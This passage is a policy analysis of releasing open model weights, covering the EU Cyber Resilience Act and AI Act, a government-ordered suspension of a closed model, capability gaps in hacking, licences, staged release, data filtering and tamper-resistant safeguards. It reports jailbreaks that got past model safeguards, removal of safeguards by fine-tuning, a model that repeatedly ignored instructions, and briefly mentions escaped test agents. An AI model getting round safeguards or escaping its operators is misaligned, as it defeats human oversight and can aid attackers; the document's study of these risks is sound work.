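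Public access lets people the developer would never have chosen run tests and repeat each other's. This matters more while testing methods are immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and argues that the field can't develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. Anthropic answers that some of the evidence would help malicious people or competitors. Each point holds for some of the evidence, so any developer should publish its test methods and results where they wouldn't help an attacker much, and invite assessors to examine the rest.

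### Who must fix flaws under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of the steps between reporting a flaw and fixing it a legal duty. It distinguishes manufacturers, which supply products commercially under their own name, from open-source software stewards, which are organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Many foundations will be stewards, and a company can also be one for a project it supports but does not make money from.

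| | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Handling flaws | Fix them promptly and provide security updates, normally for at least five years | Adopt and document a policy for secure development and for handling flaws |
| Reporting a flaw that attackers are using | A warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix | The same, to the extent that it takes part in development |
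| Maximum fine for breaking these duties | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |
| Start date | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest | 11 December 2027 |

The Act sets an early start date of September 2026 only for the article on manufacturers' reports. A separate article extends reporting to stewards and has no early date, though some accounts give September 2026 as the start of reporting for everyone.

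Moving a project to a foundation can therefore reduce the project's own duties, but a company is still responsible for any product it sells that contains the code. If Meta or a chip maker sold a device containing PyTorch, it would have a manufacturer's duties for that device whatever the PyTorch Foundation did. A company that keeps the project and sells a paid edition, or uses the software mainly to draw customers to a paid service, should expect to be treated as the manufacturer.

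The Act could also bring open projects more help. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainer and, if it has written a fix, share the relevant code. A foundation needs people ready to receive those reports, so it should decide before 2027 who answers them, who can publish an urgent release and who pays for the work.

The Act fits model weights less well. It covers AI systems sold as products, but it defines software as computer code, so it isn't clear that a file of weights published on its own would count. Its main remedy, a security update, does little about deliberate misuse of an old model.

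## What control a developer gives up by publishing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps most of its control only over people who go on using its own service.

### Which powers survive

| Power | Closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a user | Reject or suspend the account | Works only on the developer's own service; a licence can forbid a use but can't block it |
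| Monitor use | Record and examine requests | Works only on the developer's own service |
| Correct a flaw | Change the model or its filters for everyone at once | Publish a new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdraw the model | Switch it off | Delete the official copy, while other copies stay in use |

Monitoring, filters and account bans work only when requests pass through servers the developer controls, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Trained refusals come with the weights, but people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

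Hosting companies can exercise some of the control that the developer gives up. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, so few people can run it at home. Most users will probably rent access from a hosting company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. But *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that nine companies were offering the model the day after its weights came out. Someone banned by one of them can try the other eight, or rent servers and run a private copy.

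A developer that keeps its weights private can also publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. How much this matters depends on the danger. A model that is good at hacking becomes less useful to attackers as people repair the software it can break into, whereas knowledge of how to make a pathogen doesn't go out of date in the same way.

### The Fable 5 suspension and the release of GLM-5.2

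In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw a closed model in the same week that Z.ai published an open one.

| Date | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both | |
| 12 June | The US government restricts access and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone | |
| 13 June | | Z.ai offers the model to paying subscribers |
| 16 June | | Z.ai publishes the weights |
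| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions after 18 days | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order to suspend access covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

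The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company used the suspension to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Everyone who used Fable 5 from 1 July got the filter, whether they wanted it or not. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

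Z.ai could not have done this with GLM-5.2. It could have changed its own service and deleted the files from its Hugging Face page, but it could not reach the copies that other people had already made. Governments have the same problem. GuidePoint Security's *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* points out that export rules developed around physical goods such as chips, which have serial numbers and sit in places that officials can inspect.

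The suspension shows that a recall can work, but not that this one prevented any harm. Anthropic said it knew of no disclosed jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, and it disputed the reason for the order. If the flaw had been serious, the recall would have limited the public's access to three days, whereas people could have kept using published weights indefinitely.

The recall also cut off people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model. They could still use its older models, but a company that had built a product around Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight and did not know when it would return. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed to check users' nationality. *US lifts restrictions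 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

A developer that can recall a model can be ordered to recall it, so its users depend on the government as well as the company. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement between Anthropic and the administration a fragile truce. People running GLM-5.2 on their own machines did not depend on the outcome of the negotiations. AISI is worried about open weights but counts this independence among their benefits, because nobody else can change or retire a model that users hold themselves.

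### Marginal risk

Releasing an open model with dangerous capabilities doesn't necessarily increase the risk of harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that a developer should look at marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines, ordinary software and closed models.

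Their method starts from one specific threat. An assessor works out how much of that harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The next steps are to look for evidence that open models add to the harm, assess how hard the added harm would be to defend against, and state the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. Applying the method, they judged that the open models of the time added little to the risk from automated discovery of software flaws, but a good deal to the risk of people making sexual images of others without their consent.

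Suppose criminals break into 100 companies a month. After a new model comes out, they break into 110 and use the model in 60 of those cases. The model's marginal harm is 10 break-ins a month. Counting all 60 would include 50 that would have happened without the model.

Anthropic reasoned the same way about Fable 5. It found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in the Amazon report, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers already had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but others can check it by giving the same code to the same models.

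Kapoor and colleagues' judgement about software flaws is now too old to rely on, because open models have become much better at hacking. Their method still works, but its answer changes with every release, whether by the developer or anyone else.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer with one of the strongest closed models needs to know how soon an equally capable open model will appear even if it keeps its own weights private. To try to measure this for hacking, AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded novice could manage to eight that usually require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

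AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

The research group Epoch AI instead merges many benchmarks into a single index and finds when closed models first reached the best open model's current score. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Barry applied this method to hacking skills, using GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch AI has a similar estimate for general ability.

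| Measurement | What it covers | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

These rows don't establish a trend, since the tests and the models differ, but the gap is well under a year in all of them. AISI also found open models cheaper to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

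A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model whose weights were due out later that month. The results below come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

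| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average score for building attacks on known browser flaws | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten is a very rough measure of reliability, but if the rate held, an attacker with a foothold in ten similar networks would have about a 65% chance of completing the attack on at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). However, the simulated network was weakly defended, with no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms.

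AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in spring 2026, but open models have since matched it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new and better-defended simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. In June, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release, so withholding it gave the public about five months before anyone could download a comparable model, at least by this measure.

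### Ability and willingness to help

Most of these comparisons measure what a model can do without safeguards. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards, but an attacker can't do that and has to choose between an open model that helps and a more capable closed model that may refuse.

SaferAI, a non-profit, tested for this difference by giving GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 a set of hacking tasks and a set of biology tasks that could serve either research or harm. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that part of the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the most capable models are not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

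CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. This is compatible with SaferAI's result if the model's refusals depend more on the user's stated intentions than on the task requested, since an attacker has no reason to state their intentions.

The next model, GLM-5.3, had more protection. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training carries over when someone downloads the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent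 replication would be useful.

Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked broadly against xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google and xAI can fix those models for all users, but until they do, an attacker can get much the same help from them as from an open model, and the closed models are more capable.

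### How much one developer's restraint achieves

If a developer withholds its model's weights and another developer publishes an equally capable model four months later, withholding delays public access by at most four months. If publishing would have caused 10 extra break-ins a month, the delay prevents up to 40. Withholding has no further effect after that, because anyone who wants such a model can download the other one.

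The delay can be much shorter for a developer that isn't at the frontier. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, and Moonshot had promised to release those of Kimi K3, which is better at hacking, by 27 July. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.2, an open model with that level of hacking ability would have arrived about six weeks later.

The four months help only if maintainers use them to repair software. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If maintainers can repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they can repair about a third in four months (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%). If they repair none, attackers will find the same flaws in month 4.

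This reasoning is weak because every developer can use it. Suppose five developers could publish equivalent models in months 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. Each of the first four can truthfully say that holding back would delay access by only four months, so each publishes, and people get access in month 0. If all four held back, access would be delayed by sixteen months.

The four-month forecast also depends on what developers have already published. Open releases give other teams weights to build on and methods to copy, so a developer that justifies publishing by pointing to an expected rival release may be making that release come sooner. Closed models can also speed up open ones. A US government adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other things, since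 Anthropic's filters block the most dangerous answers and so would keep them out of the copied training data. This explanation is speculative and rests on an accusation, but if it is right, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

Collective restraint is hard to achieve because a single developer can end it. If four developers each have an 80% chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do so is only 41% (0.8⁴). Some of the developers are Chinese and some are American, which makes an agreement harder. A developer should therefore not assume that others will match its restraint, but it should still consider how its own release could influence them.

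### Recorded misuse

Tests show what models could do for an attacker, but there is much less evidence of what attackers have done with them, and the best-documented cases involve closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Three months later it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and had succeeded in a few cases. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites both cases as examples of what gangs could do with a model like GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

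Anthropic discovered these attacks because it could see the requests, and it then closed the accounts. The developer of an open model can't see how people use private copies, so the same crime would probably be recorded as an ordinary hack. These cases therefore don't show that closed models are more dangerous.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LameHug, which sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model and ran the commands the model returned. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28. Hugging Face hosted the copy the attackers used, so it could in principle have cut them off.

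Other reports of misuse need more careful reading. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported finding ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had written it as an experiment. GuidePoint Security reports that within days of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could adapt it for hacking, which is evidence of interest but not of an attack.

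The most worrying recent result also measures what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. There is no sign that criminals have done the same, but the cost would not deter many of them. Software makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would also help against closed models.

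Open models have also had documented security benefits. GLM-5.2, an open model, was one of the models Hugging Face used to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped test agents. Those agents ran on closed models, although nobody had set out to misuse them.

### Should developers withhold powerful weights?

Papadatos thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Saxe adds that most cybercrime isn't limited by any single difficult task, so a model that helps a little with every stage could change it more than one that excels at finding flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best.

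Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, counters that a defence that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Z.ai argues that open-source maintainers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just the few organisations that a closed developer selects. The maintainers who most need help with flaws found by AI are often volunteers with no company behind them, and they are unlikely to be among the first to get access to a restricted model.

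The Open Source Initiative's definition rules out any need to ask permission, a position it defends more on principle than on security. The June suspension added a practical argument by showing how quickly permission can disappear. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* observes that open models become more attractive as US restrictions tighten, so recalling a model to reduce risk may push users towards open models, which nobody can recall.

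Many of the most vocal participants in the debate over open weights have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from closed models, while Z.ai and Hugging Face benefit when people use open ones. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to AISI, which sells neither. AISI accepts both that open weights bring benefits and that releasing a dangerous model creates a lasting risk.

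The case for withholding weights also varies from model to model, though both sides tend to argue about open weights in general. If people can already download a model that is just as good at hacking, withholding another does little for safety and deprives users of a model they could rely on. The case for waiting is much stronger when a model has a dangerous ability that no open model has yet. On current evidence, waiting would then delay open access to that ability by roughly four to seven months, and longer if other developers also waited. A developer that waits should use those months to get the model to people who can repair software, including volunteers.

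## Ways to limit misuse of an open model, and what they cost

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still make misuse harder, but it has to act mostly before release. It can write conditions into the licence, release the model in stages, leave dangerous material out of the training data or build in safeguards that are hard to remove through further training.

Different measures affect different people. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop held with GitHub, separates reckless use from deliberate misuse. A company that launches a medical chatbot without testing it is reckless and will probably follow clear instructions if it gets them, while a ransomware gang will ignore them. Developers can help careless companies cheaply by publishing guidance and free tools, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a model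 that screens requests and answers. However, anyone running a private copy of the open model can leave these tools out.

### Licences and who can enforce them

A permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 lets people use a model for anything as long as they keep the legal notices. An acceptable-use licence grants similar rights but lists forbidden uses. BLOOM's licence, for instance, forbids using the model to give medical advice and requires anyone who shares a derivative model to pass the restrictions on. Meta's Llama licence also has an acceptable-use policy, along with conditions that protect Meta's commercial interests.

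Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese) released GLM-5.2 under MIT but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. A company with annual revenue above $10 billion needs a safety review before using the model in services for others, according to 0dev's *Zhipu AI Open-Sources GLM-5.3 Weights for Coding and Cybersecurity*. Z.ai decides the scope of the review. For everyone else, the licence works like MIT, as noze's *GLM-5.3* explains.

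| Terms | Forbidden uses | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (GLM-5.2) | None | Keep the legal notices |
| Acceptable-use licence (BLOOM) | A list, including medical advice | Pass the restrictions on |
| Llama 4 licence | A policy that covers crime, weapons and military use, among other things | Special licence for companies that had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out; "Llama" in the names of derivatives; no rights to the image-reading models for companies based in the EU |
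| GLM-5.3 licence | None for most users | Safety review for very large companies |

Only the rights holder can normally enforce a licence. If a criminal uses a Llama model to defraud someone, the victim can sue the criminal for fraud but not for breaking Meta's terms. Meta can end the offender's licence, ask a site such as Hugging Face to take down a copy, or go to court. But first it has to learn of the breach and identify the offender, which is difficult when the model runs on a private machine. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Meta said its policy prohibited this, but the company had few practical ways to stop it.

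The licence's legal basis is also uncertain. Copyright may not protect weights, because a training process, not a human author, produces them. If it doesn't, the licence is mainly a contract, which binds people who accepted it but perhaps not someone who got a copy from a third party.

Licences therefore work best against companies with assets and a reputation to lose. Z.ai's safety review applies to the firms least likely to use GLM-5.3 for crime, although a flaw in a very large company's service could hurt many people. Custom terms also put these firms off, because their lawyers have to read each new licence before engineers can use the model. Moonshot AI wrote its own terms as well. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* called Kimi K3's licence restrictive, and the model card for the model's successor, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists another custom licence.

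### What happens to the restrictions downstream

Licence restrictions tend to disappear as people build on a model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that derivative models tended to move from restrictive commercial licences to more open ones, often in violation of the parent model's licence.

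*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from models into applications, covering 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the links from a model to an application, the application's developers had dropped restrictive clauses by releasing their work under a permissive licence.

Leaving out a clause isn't misuse in itself, and many of these developers probably picked a default licence without thinking. The original terms may still bind them, but the next user sees only the permissive label and can break a restriction without knowing it existed.

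### What restrictive terms cost under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four basic duties: to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, is exempt from the first two.

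Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify for the exemption if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbids redistribution, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Llama's 700-million-user threshold therefore disqualifies it, even though the threshold affects only a handful of companies. GLM-5.3's threshold is based on revenue instead of users but works in much the same way, so Z.ai should not count on the exemption either. The guidelines are more lenient towards narrow, proportionate restrictions based on safety. A developer that wants both the exemption and some limits on use should ban a few seriously dangerous uses and leave out terms aimed at competitors.

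A model with systemic risk is not exempt under any licence. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider has all four basic duties and must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The guidelines estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro activates about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). On that basis, it would cross the threshold at

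10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, but Alibaba trained its older Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. The exemption therefore helps developers of small and medium-sized models most, and the models that raise the most concern about misuse are the least likely to qualify for it.

### Publishing in stages

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text generator it announced on 14 February 2019. It feared that people would use the model for fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out on 5 November.

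OpenAI and four outside research groups used the time to study the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that people gave text from the 355-million-parameter version an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, and text from the full version 6.91. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse up to that point. Meanwhile, two researchers from Brown University had reproduced the full model for about $50,000 and published it in August, so by the last stage OpenAI was withholding little that people couldn't already get.

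Z.ai first gave the finished GLM-5.3 to a few people, whereas OpenAI had first given everyone a weaker model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

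Moonshot AI left a similar gap in October. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on the 23rd and offered it immediately through its apps and API, with the weights to follow by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

| Model | Wait for the full weights | Who could test before then |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 264 days | OpenAI and four outside research groups |
| GLM-5.3 | About two weeks | Security partners chosen by Z.ai |
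| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 days | Moonshot, and customers through its service |

A short delay before release gives outsiders little time to test a model. CAISI took 22 days from the release of GLM-5.2's weights to finish its tests, so without an earlier start it could not have tested GLM-5.3 during Z.ai's delay. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and Fasano and colleagues published theirs on 29 September, weeks after the weights became public. The security firm Irregular published a third report at the end of October. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Z.ai could have used any of these findings if they had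 come before it released the weights.

The US and UK institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to Forkast. Assessing the model before the release made the result less certain. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, gave its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models because it came from ExploitBench alone. AISI planned to run its standard comparison only once the weights were public, Import AI (2026) reported.

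The choice of testers matters as much as the time they get. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies as partners in pre-launch trials. The trials found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. That result is useful, but it measures how well the model finds flaws in other people's software, not how well its safeguards hold. The model card released with the weights gives scores on 16 benchmarks, of which three cover hacking and none cover refusals or resistance to modification.

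A developer can run the most informative test itself before it publishes the weights, while it can still cancel the release if the results are alarming. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. It trained a copy of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The copy did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

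Two weeks is also very little time to repair software. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, according to Axios, but if maintainers repaired 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they would fix only about 5% in two weeks.

By 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the worst fears, but weak evidence about whether Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing the model helped, because attacks with private copies are hard to trace and we can't know what would have happened without the delay.

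Delaying the release of a model's weights hurts outsiders more than the developer, which can sell access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions priced from $18 to $168 a month when the weights were still unreleased. Until the weights are released, outsiders can't adapt the model, study its internal activity or run it privately. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it could enforce that limit only on its own service.

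### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Anyone with the weights can remove a model's trained refusals, so some developers try to keep the model from learning dangerous material.

Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it received more post-training. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of this approach.

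Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with their defences switched on. Each version received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to build a working attack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

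| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal cut the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points that the rest of the training had added. The model Moonshot released still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

A filtered model can be more dangerous than its unfiltered predecessor because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, testing ideas and correcting its own mistakes also gets better at attacking software, even without training on more examples of attacks. Moonshot could not remove those skills without ruining the product. It also built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so the new model probably retained whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in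 pre-training.

The removal looks more useful when judged by marginal risk than by the 9.5 points alone. If Moonshot's scores are right, the removal put K3.1 Pro below a rival open model that it would otherwise have beaten.

In *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026), Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its own comparison is with closed models that have been public for at least three months, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind them. AISI later found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks, which suggests that the margin is thin. The comparison also leaves out the closed models' safeguards.

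Removing training data also hurts defenders. Moonshot argues that open models can help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review, but a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is also less useful for confirming that a flaw is real. Moonshot also had to train a second version of the model for comparison. Other developers should do the same despite the extra expense, because without the second version nobody could have told whether removing the data had any effect.

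### *Deep Ignorance* and later filtering experiments

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a more thorough approach in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering out text related to biological threats from the start of pre-training. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to compare different filters with none. A keyword list picked out suspect documents, and a small AI classifier then decided which to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

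The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, in 10,000 steps. The filtering still substantially limited relearning, and its effect lasted more than ten times as long as that of safeguards added after pre-training.

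This is the best evidence so far that a developer can reduce misuse in a way that lasts after download, but the protection has limits. The retraining used only 300 million tokens of text, about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training, so a well-funded attacker could retrain a model on much more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the request, for example through a search tool. Exam-style questions are also only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

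Another concern is that the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* are small by current standards. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents did less damage to the abilities the researchers wanted to keep. Filtering also worked better as models grew, and the largest filtered model performed only as well in medicine as an unfiltered one trained with about 7,000 times less compute. This trend is encouraging, but the models were even smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, so it doesn't show how well filtering would work in a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

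These results probably differ from Moonshot's for two reasons. Moonshot filtered after Kimi K3 had finished pre-training, while both research teams filtered from the beginning. The subject also matters, because much dangerous biology consists of specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents, whereas a model can develop hacking skill from ordinary programming. Filtering is therefore more worthwhile for a developer worried about biology than for one worried about hacking.

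Filtering a field out of the training data also hinders the people who work in it. A vaccine laboratory may find the filtered model less helpful, and safety researchers can't use it to study the dangerous ability. A developer that publishes its training data should publish the filtered set and keep the rejected documents private, because they would make the filtering easier to reverse.

### Safeguards built to resist modification

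People who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, as CAISI points out, so researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive changes to the weights. Nobody knows how to make such safeguards impossible to remove, so researchers aim to make removing them take more resources than an attacker is willing to spend.

Developers can simulate modifications during training and reward the model for keeping its safeguards afterwards. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that their method withstood hundreds of steps of further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to the test could make apparently durable safeguards of this kind fail. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that existing methods struggled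 to withstand more than a few dozen steps of further training.

Testing has since become more systematic. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of modification. Some defences did clearly better than others, which helps developers choose between them. But a good score covers only the modifications tested, and an attacker can try others. No published defence is yet strong enough to be the main justification for releasing a dangerous model.

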